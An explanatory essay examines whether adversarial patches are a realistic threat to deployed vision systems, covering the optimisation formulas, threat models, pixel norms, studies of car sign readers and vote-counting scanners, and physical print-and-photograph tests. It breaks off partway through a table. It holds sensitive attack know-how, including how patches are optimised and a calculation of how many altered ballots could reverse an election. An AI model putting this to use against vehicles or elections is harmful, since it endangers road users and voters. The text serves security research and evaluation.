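# Whether adversarial patches are a realistic threat to deployed vision systems

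## What an adversarial patch is and what makes a threat model realistic

An adversarial patch is a visible printed pattern, confined to one part of a scene and optimised to make a vision model err. It can be a sticker on a road sign, a poster on a wall or a print on a shirt. The name goes back to *Adversarial Patch* (2017) by Brown, Mané and colleagues, who put a printed sticker beside a banana and got an image classifier to classify the image as a toaster. Researchers have since tested patches on models for driving, surveillance and face recognition, and they still disagree about whether patches threaten deployed systems. Some of that disagreement is about measurements, but much of it arises because researchers mean quite different things by "realistic".

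### Classifiers, detectors and how to fool them

An image classifier takes a whole image and returns one label from a fixed list, along with a probability for each label. Engineers train it by adjusting its weights, a very large set of internal numbers, until its labels for example images mostly match the labels people gave them. An object detector draws boxes around the objects in an image and gives each box a class and a confidence score. Driver assistance systems use detectors because the software has to locate a stop sign in the frame before reacting to it. One-stage detectors such as YOLO locate and classify objects in a single pass. Two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN first propose regions that may hold an object and then classify each one, which is slower and usually more accurate.

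An untargeted attack on a classifier aims for any wrong label, while a targeted attack aims for a specific one. An attacker can also make a detector miss an object that is present (a hiding attack) or report one that is absent (an appearing attack). The patches in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026), for example, lower the objectness score, the detector's estimate that a box contains any object, so that the detector misses vehicles rather than mislabelling them. A patch made for a classifier usually fails on a detector. In *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks*, Sharma, Bian and colleagues (2022) attribute this to the patch having to disrupt many proposed boxes at once, rather than change a single label.

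### The two optimisation problems

Most research on fooling vision models concerns small-norm perturbations, changes to an image's pixels kept below a fixed mathematical size and usually too small to see. To find one, the attacker solves

$$\delta^{*}=\arg\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\epsilon}\; J(\theta,\;x+\delta,\;y)$$

The image is $x$, a list of pixel values, and $y$ is its correct label. The model's weights are $\theta$. The loss $J$ is a number that grows as the model's output moves away from the correct label. The attacker controls only $\delta$, which holds one small change for each pixel value, so $x+\delta$ is the altered image. The norm $\|\delta\|_p$ measures the overall size of the change, $p$ determines how that size is measured, and $\epsilon$ is the largest size allowed. "Arg max" means the $\delta$ that makes the loss as high as possible. With the common choice $p=\infty$, the norm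 is the biggest change to any single value. If pixel values run from 0 to 255 and $\epsilon$ is 8, the attacker may change every value in the image by at most 8.

For a universal patch, one meant to work on many images and not on one chosen in advance, Brown and colleagues posed a different problem, shown here with some of the letters changed:

$$q^{*}=\arg\max_{q}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\,t,\,l}\,\log P\big(c \mid A(q,x,l,t)\big)$$

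Here $q$ is the patch, $q^{*}$ is the finished patch, and $c$ is the label the attacker has chosen. $X$ is a set of training images, $T$ is a range of transformations such as rotations and changes of size, and $L$ is a range of positions in the picture; $x$, $t$ and $l$ are random draws from each. The operator $A(q,x,l,t)$ transforms the patch by $t$ and pastes it onto image $x$ at position $l$. $P(c\mid\cdot)$ is the probability that the classifier assigns to $c$ for the resulting picture. The logarithm makes the sum easier to optimise, and for any one picture, increasing the logarithm also increases the probability. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all the draws.

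In notation adapted from Sharma and colleagues, pasting a patch $q$ onto an image $x$ gives the new image $(1-m)\odot x + m\odot q$, where the mask $m$ is 1 under the patch and 0 everywhere else, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The patch completely replaces the part of the scene it covers and leaves the rest unchanged.

Attackers compute small-norm perturbations and patches in much the same way. They run the model, calculate the gradient (how much a slight change to each pixel would raise the objective), adjust the pixels slightly to raise it, and repeat. For a small-norm perturbation, they trim the change back inside the limit $\epsilon$ after every step. For a patch, they draw new images, positions, sizes and rotations at every step and adjust only the patch's own pixels. Averaging over these draws lets one pattern work in conditions the attacker cannot control. Athalye, Engstrom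 and colleagues introduced this technique, called expectation over transformation, in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017).

The important difference between the two formulas is that the patch formula drops the limit $\epsilon$. A patch may use any colours the printer can produce, at full contrast, and is limited only in the area it covers. However, it has to work on average over scenes that its maker has never photographed. One formula raises a loss and the other raises the score of a chosen label, but this difference is incidental because an attacker can pose either problem either way. Brown and colleagues also describe a camouflaged patch with the limit $\|q-q_0\|_\infty<\epsilon$, which keeps it close to an innocent-looking design $q_0$ that the attacker picked, rather than to the scene. Not every patch has to be universal, though. An attacker who cares about one junction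 can fill $X$ with pictures of that junction.

### What a threat model contains

A threat model states what an attacker wants, knows and can do. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams et al., 2018) calls these the attacker's goal, knowledge and action space. The action space is the set of inputs or changes the attacker is allowed to make, and the paper distinguishes five, ranging from undetectable changes to any input at all. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) uses nearly the same division and argues that without a threat model, nobody can design an experiment that could disprove a security claim.

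Both formulas already contain an action space. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) defines the small-norm problem with a set $S$ of permitted changes that "formalizes the manipulative power of the adversary". $S$ contains every change smaller than $\epsilon$, applied to an image that the attacker did not choose. In the patch problem, the action space is any pattern inside a confined area, and $X$, $T$ and $L$ describe what the attacker cannot control.

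Threat models differ in how much the attacker knows about the target model. In a white-box attack, the attacker designs the pattern with full knowledge of the target, including its weights, and can therefore calculate the gradients directly. In a black-box attack, the attacker designs the pattern without those weights. Some black-box attackers can submit test images to the target and study its outputs, while others have no access to it until the day of the attack. An attacker without access needs a surrogate model, which is a model they do hold and use as a stand-in. They design a white-box attack on the surrogate and hope for transfer, which occurs when an attack designed on one model succeeds on another. The US standards agency NIST (2025) adds "gray-box" for cases in between, such as an attacker who knows a model's architecture but not its weights.

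NIST describes white-box tests as a way to test a system against the worst case. They do not usually assume that real attackers have the model's weights. Carlini and colleagues defend them with a principle from cryptography, that a defence should hold even when the enemy knows how it works. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* likewise assumes full knowledge to find an upper bound on the vulnerability. This is sound practice for anyone building a defence, but it becomes misleading when a reader takes the resulting success rate as the chance that an outsider with a printed patch would succeed. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) calls white-box attacks "unrealistic against most real-world systems", because companies guard their weights closely.

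*Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wong, Li and colleagues, 2025) sets out an unusually complete threat model for a printed patch, which it tests in a driving simulator. The attacker wants to make a self-driving vehicle stop or leave its lane. The attacker knows the weights of the model that processes the camera image, perhaps because the developer took it from a public repository, but does not know the vehicle's other sensor inputs, its steering controller or its override rules. The attacker can print one patch and fix it to a road, sign or building in a public place under the attacker's control, but cannot alter it afterwards or interfere with the GPS or laser readings. Because no human is driving, the patch does not need to escape human notice. Each of these assumptions can be challenged separately. In particular, the results may not apply if the attacker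 lacks the weights or the car has an attentive driver.

### Four meanings of "realistic"

In much of the literature, "realistic", "practical" and "real-world" mean that someone can make the pattern, put it in front of a camera and still get the wrong output. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2022), in *Visual Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Physical World*, call physical attacks more practical than digital ones in this sense, because they alter the object before the camera records it rather than the pixels afterwards. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, doubted that the methods of the time could fool a moving car, and concluded that it would misread a perturbed stop sign only from a small range of distances. Athalye and colleagues answered with a 3D-printed turtle, patterned over its whole shell, that a classifier labelled a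 rifle in 82 of 100 photographs from varied viewpoints. They called adversarial examples "a practical concern in real-world systems". The turtle is strong evidence that such attacks are physically possible, but the classifier was a standard research model, so the experiment did not establish the claim about real-world systems.

Effectiveness on products in use is a harder test. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested published attacks that hide traffic signs on four commercial car models. They saw no effect in 28 of 30 combinations of sign, attack, surrogate and car. The paper also describes patches as "low-cost, highly deployable", which is consistent with these results because a sticker is cheap and easy to put up whether or not the car reacts to it.

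Others ask whether an attacker would want to use the attack. Gilmer and colleagues point out that stickers designed to fool a car's sign reader take effort and expertise, while anybody can knock the sign over. Carlini and colleagues concede in a footnote that real adversaries may have little financial reason to harm self-driving cars. Neither remark denies that the stickers work. Justin Gilmer also co-wrote *Adversarial Patch*, which reports that a printed patch fools classifiers in the real world. His two papers don't contradict each other on "realism", because one is about whether a patch works and the other is about whether an attacker would choose it over simpler methods.

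The last meaning of "realistic" is that the attack is already happening. A documented attack is one where public evidence shows that someone used a patch against a working system for their own ends and without the operator's consent. A test on a real product by people studying or publicising its weakness is only a research demonstration. NIST draws a similar line when it notes that researchers carried out several successful evasions of malware and email filters that "did not result in attacks in the wild". Even a documented attack would not prove that the patch worked, since people sometimes rely on tools that do not work.

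A researcher and a security engineer may agree on every fact about adversarial patches and still disagree about whether they are a realistic threat, because they use different tests. The researcher calls them realistic because they still work after being printed, while the engineer disagrees because nobody has been caught using one.

### Five conditions

For a patch to be a fully realistic threat to a deployed system, five conditions must all hold. Suppose someone plans to make cars run a particular stop sign using an optimised sticker.

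1. The attacker can place the pattern where the camera will record it, and it stays there. The plan fails here if a road crew peels the sticker off before the intended cars arrive, however good the pattern was.
2. The attacker can design the pattern without inside knowledge. If the attacker optimised the sticker on a public detector and the car maker uses a different, secret one, the sticker may be no more to it than graffiti.
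3. The pattern gets through the camera intact. From far off, the sign covers only a few pixels and fine detail blurs away; glare or a poor print can spoil the colours close up. *AdvScene* (2026) treats this as the central problem of a deployed patch, which its maker optimises once and which cameras then record from changing distances and angles.
4. The whole system fails, and not only the model. Model-level success is the share of images or video frames in which the model gives the wrong output. System-level success is failure of the complete product at its task. A detector could miss the sign in most frames, yet a few correct frames early in the approach may be enough for the car to brake. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, saw this happen in simulation with the published attacks they tested, before they designed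 a stronger one.
5. The attacker would prefer the patch to simpler means. The sticker might work perfectly and still lose out to a bag over the sign.

A patch attack is physically possible only if it meets the placement and capture conditions. To work against real products, it must also meet the knowledge and system failure conditions, and to appeal to an attacker, it must meet the preference condition. All five have to hold, so even very strong evidence for one cannot make up for a failure in another. A test that gives the attacker the model's weights, a clean view or an undisturbed sign assumes one of these conditions instead of testing it.

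Meeting one condition can also make another harder to meet. A bigger sticker is easier for a distant camera to resolve, but a passer-by is more likely to report it. Sharma and colleagues observe that early patches became less effective as designers tried harder to hide them from human eyes. An attacker needs one patch that meets all five conditions, and separate experiments, each with a patch suited to its own test, do not show that such a patch exists.

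## Why small, invisible perturbations are called unrealistic

Most research on defending vision models assumes that an attacker can only make small-norm perturbations to an image picked at random. Gilmer and colleagues found these "standard rules" in well over fifty papers on defences, many of them presented as security research. They accept that models fail under such perturbations, but deny that real attackers have to follow the rules. They argue that attackers seldom have to start from a fixed image, that they seldom need a change nobody can notice, and that pixel norms are a poor measure of what people notice.

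### The three premises

A spammer who hides an advertisement in a picture composes the whole picture to get past the filter, so there is no original for it to resemble. Even an attacker who cares about one particular object can often change more than the small-perturbation rules allow. For example, someone targeting a road junction can alter the sign, the pole and anything else nearby.

Attackers may well prefer a subtle change, but few need one. If an invisible change fails, they can try a visible one or start from a different image. A defence that blocks only invisible changes therefore stops an attacker only where visible changes would be useless.

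Even if an attacker did need an invisible change, a norm would be an unreliable measure of whether people would notice it. Hardly anyone would see that a picture had been shifted sideways by one pixel, but the shift is large under a norm, which compares the two pictures pixel by pixel. A noticeable change can also be small under a norm. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a set of images that are all the same Euclidean distance from an original, though some look almost untouched and others badly damaged. Whether a person notices a change also depends on how long they look and whether they have a reason to look for one, which no norm takes into account.

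"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" adds a simple check called the test set attack, in which the attacker changes nothing and submits ordinary images until the model gets one wrong. Many defences against small perturbations make a model less accurate on ordinary images, which makes this attack easier. Ian Goodfellow, a co-author, partly disagrees. He thinks the number of errors matters less for security than how easily an attacker can find one and repeat it.

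### Five action spaces

Gilmer and colleagues sort attackers by what they are free to submit, from the most restricted to the least.

| Action space | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given image, with changes that no person can detect | None they found compelling |
| Content-preserving perturbation | A given image, changed in any way that keeps its content | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
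| Non-suspicious input | Anything that looks like a real input to a person | A banned visitor in disguise, passing both a face recognition camera and human guards |
| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries a required payload | Spam that still has to deliver its advertisement |
| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

Whether an attacker needs to hide a change depends on who will see it. Viewers of the pirated boxing match want the attack to succeed and will put up with a cropped or re-filmed picture. The guards want to keep the banned visitor out, but they don't know every banned face. He has to look like an ordinary person, but he doesn't have to look almost exactly like himself. Nobody watches the phone thief, so he doesn't need to hide any changes.

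The authors looked for a real product or service where an attacker would need an undetectable change, but were "unable to find a compelling example that required indistinguishability", so the top row has no example. They considered candidates that other researchers had proposed, including a licence plate that looks normal to a police officer but that a traffic camera misreads. However, people can review the camera's pictures, and a driver who gets someone else's fine can contest it, so a person will very likely check a misread plate. An attacker would do better with a clear spray that overexposes the photograph, because a human reviewer couldn't read the plate either.

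The authors looked for a realistic case of small, invisible perturbations and did not find one. They call their scenarios sketches and allow that such a case may yet turn up. One good counterexample would correct them on this point, but it would not justify using norms to decide what counts as invisible.

### What a norm measures

A worked example shows how badly norms can rank attacks. Take a colour image 224 pixels wide and 224 high, with values from 0 to 1. It has 50,176 pixels and, with three colour values for each, 150,528 values. A patch of 50 by 50 pixels covers 2,500 pixels, or 5% of the image, and replaces 7,500 values. Suppose that it changes each of them by 0.5. The Euclidean norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so the patch has size

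$$\|\delta\|_2=0.5\times\sqrt{7{,}500}\approx 43.3$$

Now take a small-norm perturbation that changes every value in the image by 8/255, which is about 0.031:

$$\|\delta\|_2=\tfrac{8}{255}\times\sqrt{150{,}528}\approx 12.2$$

By this measure the patch is three and a half times as large. Other common norms give other answers.

| Measure | 50 by 50 patch | 8/255 everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Number of values changed ($\ell_0$) | 7,500 | 150,528 |
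| Sum of the changes ($\ell_1$) | 3,750 | about 4,720 |
| Euclidean size ($\ell_2$) | 43.3 | 12.2 |
| Largest single change ($\ell_\infty$) | 0.5 | 0.031 |

The patch is the larger attack by two of the four measures and the smaller by the other two. The attacker's situation doesn't determine which measure to use. A person with a printer can easily produce the patch but cannot add a faint, exact change to every value that a distant camera records. A person who has broken into the camera's software could do either.

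Perturbations of equal size can also differ in how visible they are and how they affect a classifier. Changing each value in a 14 by 14 square by 0.5 gives a Euclidean size of 12.1, almost the same as the faint change to the whole image, but the square is easy to see. Brightening the whole picture evenly by 8/255 gives exactly the same size as the adversarial perturbation on all four measures, but would rarely cause a classifier to make a mistake. The one-pixel shift has a Euclidean size of about 39, close to that of the patch, if neighbouring values typically differ by 0.1 (as a root mean square).

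A norm limit still allows a precise claim about a model. If a defender proves that no change below a Euclidean size of 12.2 alters the output, that is a real guarantee, but it doesn't cover the 50 by 50 patch or measure how hard any attack would be to carry out.

### Uploads and deniability

One objection is that some attackers do control every pixel. Someone who uploads a picture to a website sends the file directly to the site's model, with no printer or camera to blur a faint perturbation, so small-norm attacks are certainly feasible. But the uploader has more freedom than the standard rules allow. A person who posts a compromising picture to harass someone only needs the victim to remain recognisable, so they can add borders, crop heavily or use strange colours. Gilmer and colleagues add that the site may ban the account at the first forbidden upload, which makes full knowledge of the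 model a doubtful assumption too.

Another objection is that invisibility is useful to an attacker even when it isn't essential. A sign that looks untouched stays in place longer, and whoever altered it can deny having done so. Gilmer and colleagues concede both advantages but reply that they don't limit attackers to invisible changes. That seems right for most of their scenarios. Going unnoticed doesn't help the phone thief, for example, but it matters most where many people handle the object before the machine reads it and where one complaint could expose the scheme.

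### Paper ballots

Elections fit that description. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (Mahmood, Verma et al., 2025) studies an attacker who has compromised a company that prints ballots. The attacker adds a faint pattern to the empty bubble beside one candidate's name, so that a machine learning model in the vote-counting scanner reads the bubble as filled. Voters inspect the ballot and write on it, so the bubble has to look empty. The attacker also cannot choose a different starting image, because a blank bubble has a fixed design. Voluntary US standards call for manufacturers to publish how their machines classify marks, which makes a white-box attack more plausible than it is for a car.

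The attack can change the result of a close election even if the model resists 90% of attacks, a rate that would look excellent in most robustness papers. Suppose a two-candidate race has a 2-point margin and 12% of voters leave the contest blank. If the attacker alters every ballot, the scanner misreads one altered bubble in ten, and 30% of the voters whose ballots then show two marks submit them anyway, the expected loser wins by about half a point.

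Kamal, Eada and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems*, turn this into a general formula. Let $p_b$ be the share of voters who choose the rightful winner, $\Delta$ the winner's true lead and $p_c$ the share of ballots with an altered bubble. They assume that the scanner always reads an altered bubble as filled and that officials discard ballots with two marks. The winner's expected lead is then

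$$\Delta-p_c\,(1+\Delta-p_b)$$

In the race above, $\Delta$ is 0.02 and $p_b$ is 0.45, so the attacker erases the lead by altering 3.5% of ballots. The full formula also accounts for chance. With 34,000 votes, about the average for a Nevada state legislative race in 2020, the attacker would need to alter roughly 5% of ballots, or 1,700, for a 95% chance of success.

Mahmood and colleagues printed altered ballot bubbles on an office laser printer, scanned them, and found that the process "drastically degrades" the signal. About 99% of the attacks still worked against the weakest of their six models, a simple linear classifier, but no imperceptible attack worked against the more resilient models. The linear classifier was also poorly suited to the task. After training on ambiguous marks, it got only 60% of a mixed validation set right, while the other five models got 91% to 94%. None of the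 models came from a real voting machine.

Kamal and colleagues then printed and scanned 144,000 examples. The strongest attacks on a computer limited the Euclidean size of the perturbation or the largest single change, while the strongest on paper limited the sum of the changes or, for some models, the Euclidean size. The digital ranking of attacks was therefore a poor guide to the printed one, even in a setting where small norms make sense. *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems* (2026) covers attackers who lack the model's weights, with another 32,000 printed and scanned examples.

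Ballots are a better candidate for the empty row in the table than anything Gilmer and colleagues examined. The attack remains hypothetical, and a hand count would still give the true result because the altered bubbles look empty to people. We can also learn little from it about cameras in streets, because a scanner presses the paper flat, lights it evenly and reads it from a fixed distance.

### Printing and photographing an invisible change

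In *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, Xu, Szyller and colleagues (2024) argue that engineers have been too quick to treat the distortions of printers and cameras as a natural defence. They challenge the expectation that if a scanner destroys most of a faint signal, a handheld camera will destroy even more.

The technical obstacle is that the attacker cannot calculate the gradient directly, because a printer and a camera stand between the digital pixels and the model, and nobody has an exact formula for what they do. Xu and colleagues print the altered image, photograph it and run the model on the photograph, which gives them the true loss. When they calculate the gradient, they treat the distortion as a fixed offset:

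$$f\big(d(x+\delta)\big)=f(x+\delta+C),\qquad C=d(x+\delta)-(x+\delta)$$

Here $f$ is the model, $d$ stands for everything that printing, photographing and cropping do to the image, and $C$ is the difference between the digital image and its photograph. The approximation is crude, but brightening a pixel in the file usually brightens it in the photograph too. The attack algorithms they use need only the direction of each change, not its exact effect. After each adjustment, they print and photograph the image again.

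They tried this on six photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images, using 113 printouts from a colour laser printer, a handheld iPhone and a ResNet-50 classifier whose weights they had. The classifier got five of the six unaltered images right, both on the computer and on paper. Under an ordinary attack with a limit of 4/255, it got none right on the computer but three right after printing. When they made printing and photographing part of the process of computing the attack, the classifier got none of the six printed images right at 4/255, 8/255 or 16/255, and two right at 2/255.

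So the common claim that printing destroys small perturbations is not always true. The experiment used only six images, one printer and one phone, so it supports little beyond that. The attacker had the model's weights and could photograph every trial version with the same camera that took the final picture. Printed markers helped the software straighten and crop each photograph. Most importantly, the attacker altered the whole image that the model received, which on a street would mean altering the entire view. Xu and colleagues conclude that engineers should assume physical attacks can be as effective as digital ones, but they measured a large gap between how much each raised the loss.

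They also made an imperceptible patch, which is closer to what someone could put on a wall, but they tested it only in the driving simulator CARLA. The patch was a piece of city art, altered by at most 8/255, in 20 simulated scenes. It cut a detector's average precision, a combined score for finding objects and avoiding false reports, from 43.29% to 4.22%. With a limit of 2/255, the score fell only to 33.20%, and with no limit it fell to zero. An unlimited patch that they designed without using the simulator's rendering lowered the score only to 38.73%. In this test, accurately modelling what the camera would see helped the attacker more than being free to use strong colours.

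Later work supports that last point. *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025) reports that 99.34% of pixels differed on average between digital patches and their prints, and that even consecutive captures of one unchanged scene differed. It recommends optimising patches in front of a real camera. *IAP* (2025) goes beyond flat sheets of paper by testing printed "invisible" patches photographed from varying viewpoints, with an average success rate of 70% but only five images per object. Conspicuous patterns remain the usual choice, and *Adversarial Wear and Tear* (2025) gives the usual reason, which is that a physical attack has to keep working as lighting, pose and distance change.

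### A minimum test, or basic science

Many researchers would defend work on small perturbations without claiming that it describes real attackers. One defence is that it provides a minimum test. An attacker who can change anything can also make small changes, so a model that fails under small changes cannot be safe against an attacker with more freedom. Catherine Olsson argues along these lines in *Unsolved research problems vs. real-world threat models* (2019). She treats small perturbations as a proof of concept and argues that a system is unsafe if its safety depends on its classifier never making an obvious mistake. Nicholas Carlini makes a similar point in the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, using a picture of a cat that a model labels guacamole. He says that nobody is going to attack anything that way, but that the example points to something fundamental.

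The inference holds for an attacker who can make small changes to every pixel, but not for one with a sticker, who can change one area drastically and nothing elsewhere. A model could fail the minimum test and still withstand every sticker this attacker can print.

Passing the test is even less informative. Gilmer and colleagues examined Mądry and colleagues' defence for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. At the time, nobody had broken that defence within the perturbation limit it was designed for. When they altered the background without limit but left the digit alone, every image remained readable, yet the model's accuracy fell to zero. They also caused errors by drawing a single line across the image at a random angle, which took a median of six tries and didn't require the model's weights or training data. *Natural Color Fool* (2022) reports a similar weakness on larger images,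 where big but natural-looking colour changes got past a set of published defences 48.1% of the time on average.

Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, justifies norm limits differently. He calls them a toy game for basic research and "not a current, applied security problem". He explains that their purpose was to give researchers correct labels for new test images, not to keep changes invisible. Asking people to label images is slow and expensive, but if a new image is close enough to one that already has a label, the researcher can reuse that label. The limit should therefore be as large as possible without changing what the image shows.

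This purpose also explains the popularity of the norm that measures the largest change to any single pixel. Goodfellow compares a handwritten 4 and a 9 that are 2.83 apart in Euclidean distance. Random noise of up to 0.3 per pixel leaves a 4 readable but has a Euclidean size of 4.8, so a Euclidean limit loose enough to allow the noise would also let an attacker turn the 4 into the 9. Under the largest-change norm, the noise has a size of 0.3 and the closest pair of different digits is 0.76 apart, so a limit between the two allows the noise without letting an attacker turn one digit into another.

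This is a persuasive defence of the research, but it gives up the security claim altogether. Whether the toy problem has proved useful is still in dispute. Gilmer and colleagues, including Goodfellow, write that its inventors hoped a solution would carry over to other problems. The best defences train directly against norm-limited attacks and seem to help only against those attacks. A 2018 essay on their paper, *An Adversarial Adversarial Paper Review Review*, compares the field to someone searching for a key only under the streetlight.

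### A contest without norms

Researchers had practical reasons to study perturbations bounded by a norm. *Fine-grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2019) points out that without a norm, it is hard to compare the strength of two attacks fairly and unclear how to define a provable defence. In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018) proposed a contest that would use human judges instead of a norm. The organisers included Tom Brown, who had led the work on the original adversarial patch, and Goodfellow. Brown and Olsson (2018) justified the contest in their announcement, *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, by arguing, like Gilmer and colleagues, that real attackers often don't have to keep their changes small.

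The task was to tell birds from bicycles. A model could answer "bird", "bicycle" or abstain, but it had to classify at least 80% of a clean set of images correctly so that it couldn't win by always abstaining. Attackers would get the model's code and weights and could submit any picture, including photographs, computer renderings and collages. The model was broken if it confidently called a picture a bicycle when every human judge agreed that it plainly showed a bird. The first model to survive 90 days would earn half the prize money, and the rest would go to successful attackers.

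Under these contest rules, entrants don't have to start from a given image or keep their changes within a norm limit. An image of a bird with a printed patch beside it would be allowed, as long as the judges still saw an obvious bird. But the contest tested worst-case reliability rather than modeling a particular attacker, since it gave everyone the model's weights and let them submit image files directly.

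Before opening the *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* contest, the organisers ran a warm-up with three fixed attacks. One limited the largest single change, one limited the Euclidean size of the change, and one shifted and rotated the image. An ordinary network trained on ImageNet kept 92.2% accuracy under the shifts and rotations but only 1.6% and 4.0% under the two norm-limited attacks. The organisers promised to launch the full contest once somebody had conclusively solved the warm-up. In December 2019, Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato submitted a model that scored 100% on all three attacks. In November 2025, nearly six years later, the project page still listed that entry as awaiting verification and the contest as in preparation. The organisers had warned at the outset that defences against fixed attacks would probably not generalise, but the scoreboard recorded only defences of that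 kind.

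## Why a visible patch is thought closer to what a physical attacker can do

An attacker who doesn't try to hide the patch can use strong colours, but has to leave the rest of the picture unchanged. In 2017, Brown and colleagues argued that someone attacking a camera with physical objects would happily make that trade. Most later work on patches builds on their argument and experiments.

### The original argument

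Brown and colleagues first argue that an attacker needs to know little about the scene. An attacker must have an image before perturbing it, but can finish a universal patch before deciding where to put it. They say the patch works without the attacker knowing in advance the lighting, the camera angle, the other objects in view or even the type of classifier. One person could therefore design a patch and post it online for anyone to print.

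Brown and colleagues also think attackers have little reason to hide a patch. Many systems run without a person checking every input, and people who notice the sticker "may not understand the intent of the patch" and may take it for art. In the workshop version of the paper, they imagine an airport surveillance system that looks for weapons and laptops. A patch on one of these objects might fool the software, even though anyone could see it.

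Brown and colleagues argue that patches work because a classifier must give one label to a picture that may contain several things, so it learns in training to pick out the most salient item. The attacker designs the patch to be more salient to the network than any real object. *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection* (2019) says that, to some extent, the attack simply adds a "deep net toaster" to the picture, and the classifier can give only one answer. Brown and colleagues accordingly expected a detector, which can give many answers, to report a toaster where the patch was and treat the rest of the picture normally. Sharma and colleagues regard the salience explanation as refuted and contrast the original patch with LaVAN, a smaller one that was about as effective but was not robust to being moved or rotated.

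### The 2017 experiments

Brown and colleagues used five classifiers trained on ImageNet: Inception v3, ResNet-50, Xception, VGG16 and VGG19. They optimised one patch on all five models together and averaged its success across them. They optimised another on a single model and tested it on that model. For a black-box test, they optimised a patch on four models and tested it on the fifth. The control was an ordinary photograph of a toaster. At each patch size, they pasted the patch at random positions on 400 randomly chosen images and counted how often the classifier gave the chosen label.

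Optimised patches did far better than a photograph of a toaster when success was plotted against the share of the image covered. The photograph is an important control because the finished patch sometimes resembles its target class. Without it, a sceptic could say that the classifiers were just recognising a picture of a toaster.

A universal patch has to be fairly large. Brown and colleagues compare it with an earlier attack that changed a single pixel in a 32 by 32 image, about 0.1% of the picture, and fooled a classifier on most images. The one-pixel attacker knew the model, fitted the change to one image and accepted any wrong label. A patch must cover much more of the picture if it has to produce a chosen label on any image, at any position and on an unfamiliar model.

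The black-box test is also easier than it sounds. All five models learned from the same images, and VGG16 and VGG19 are versions of one design with different numbers of layers. If VGG19 is the held-out model, the attacker has already optimised the patch on VGG16.

The physical test used a patch printed on a standard colour printer. VGG16 labelled a photograph of a banana and a notebook on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. With the patch on the table, the label changed to "toaster", with 99% confidence. This was a white-box demonstration, because VGG16 was one of the models used to design the patch. The paper gives no success rate over repeated photographs, and it recommends keeping the printed patch within 20 degrees of upright.

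They also pointed a third-party phone app called Demitasse at the printed patch, which had some effect, but only when it filled a large part of the picture. They suggest the patch may have lost strength because they had not adjusted its colours for printing. This test gave the weakest result in the paper, though it was the closest to a real attack because it was the only one to combine a printed patch, a camera and a model they did not control.

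### Newer models

These results are for five classifiers from 2017 or earlier, all convolutional networks, which build their answer from small neighbourhoods of pixels. Many newer models are vision transformers, which cut the picture into tiles and let every tile influence the others. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2025) reports that an earlier universal patch designed for transformers succeeded up to 97.1% of the time on ViT-B/16, a standard vision transformer.

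*Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities* (2026) tested a universal patch on infrared pictures and on CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text and provides the visual input for many systems that answer questions about images. In its published examples, CLIP labelled the clean pictures "person" with at least 96% probability. With the patch, its top answers were "zebra", "giraffe", "elephant" and "frisbee", with probabilities from 50% to 93%. The patch had less effect on LLaVA-1.6, a model that uses CLIP to write descriptions. A score for how well its captions fitted the pictures fell from 68.01 to 52.77, while three rival patterns lowered it only to 61–64. A longer answer may be harder to make entirely wrong than a single label, which would fit the "deep net toaster" account.

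The weakness has therefore outlasted the original models, although these are openly available research models and not products.

### Testing the premises

The case for treating patches as the realistic kind of attack rests on four premises:

1. The attacker controls objects in front of the camera, not the pixels it records.
2. A confined pattern is easy to print and put in place.
3. One patch works in many scenes.
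4. Being visible costs little where nobody is watching or nobody understands what the patch is for.

Nearly any outsider who wants to fool a street camera or a passing car can alter objects in the scene but not the pixels of the image, which rules out most small-norm perturbations. This supports patches less directly, because people can do many other things with objects. USENIX's *VehicleSec '26 Technical Sessions* (2026), the programme of a vehicle security conference, includes a study of mirrors and lidar, the laser sensor that many self-driving cars use to measure distance. A flat mirror of 0.18 square metres, which cost under $60 and required no printing or optimisation, produced false objects that the software classified as vehicles with 74% confidence.

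*Adversarial Machine Learning in the Physical Domain* (Drenkow, Fendley and colleagues, 2021) argues that patches suit physical attackers, who can print them on a continuous surface and place them easily in a scene. But its experiments found that a patch's size was a driving factor in its success. *Suppress with a Patch* (2022) measured the same effect on object detectors, using eight test images. Patches smaller than 60 by 60 pixels never got above 50% success. At 100 by 100 pixels, or 5.78% of the picture, success passed 90% under ideal conditions, and larger patches added little.

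A printed patch that covers 5.78% of the picture can be very large. Suppose a camera takes a square picture covering 60 degrees in each direction. Ten metres away, its view is about 11.5 metres across, so a square patch would have to be 2.8 metres wide to cover that share. At two metres, it would have to be 56 centimetres wide. *Suppress with a Patch* also concludes that a patch covering enough of the picture must either be close to the camera or be too large to carry.

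Attackers can use smaller patches if they put them on the object they want to hide. *Breaking the Illusion* (2024) measured a detector's average confidence in four objects with patches of different sizes on them.

| Patch width | Person | Bottle | Plant | Tennis racket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
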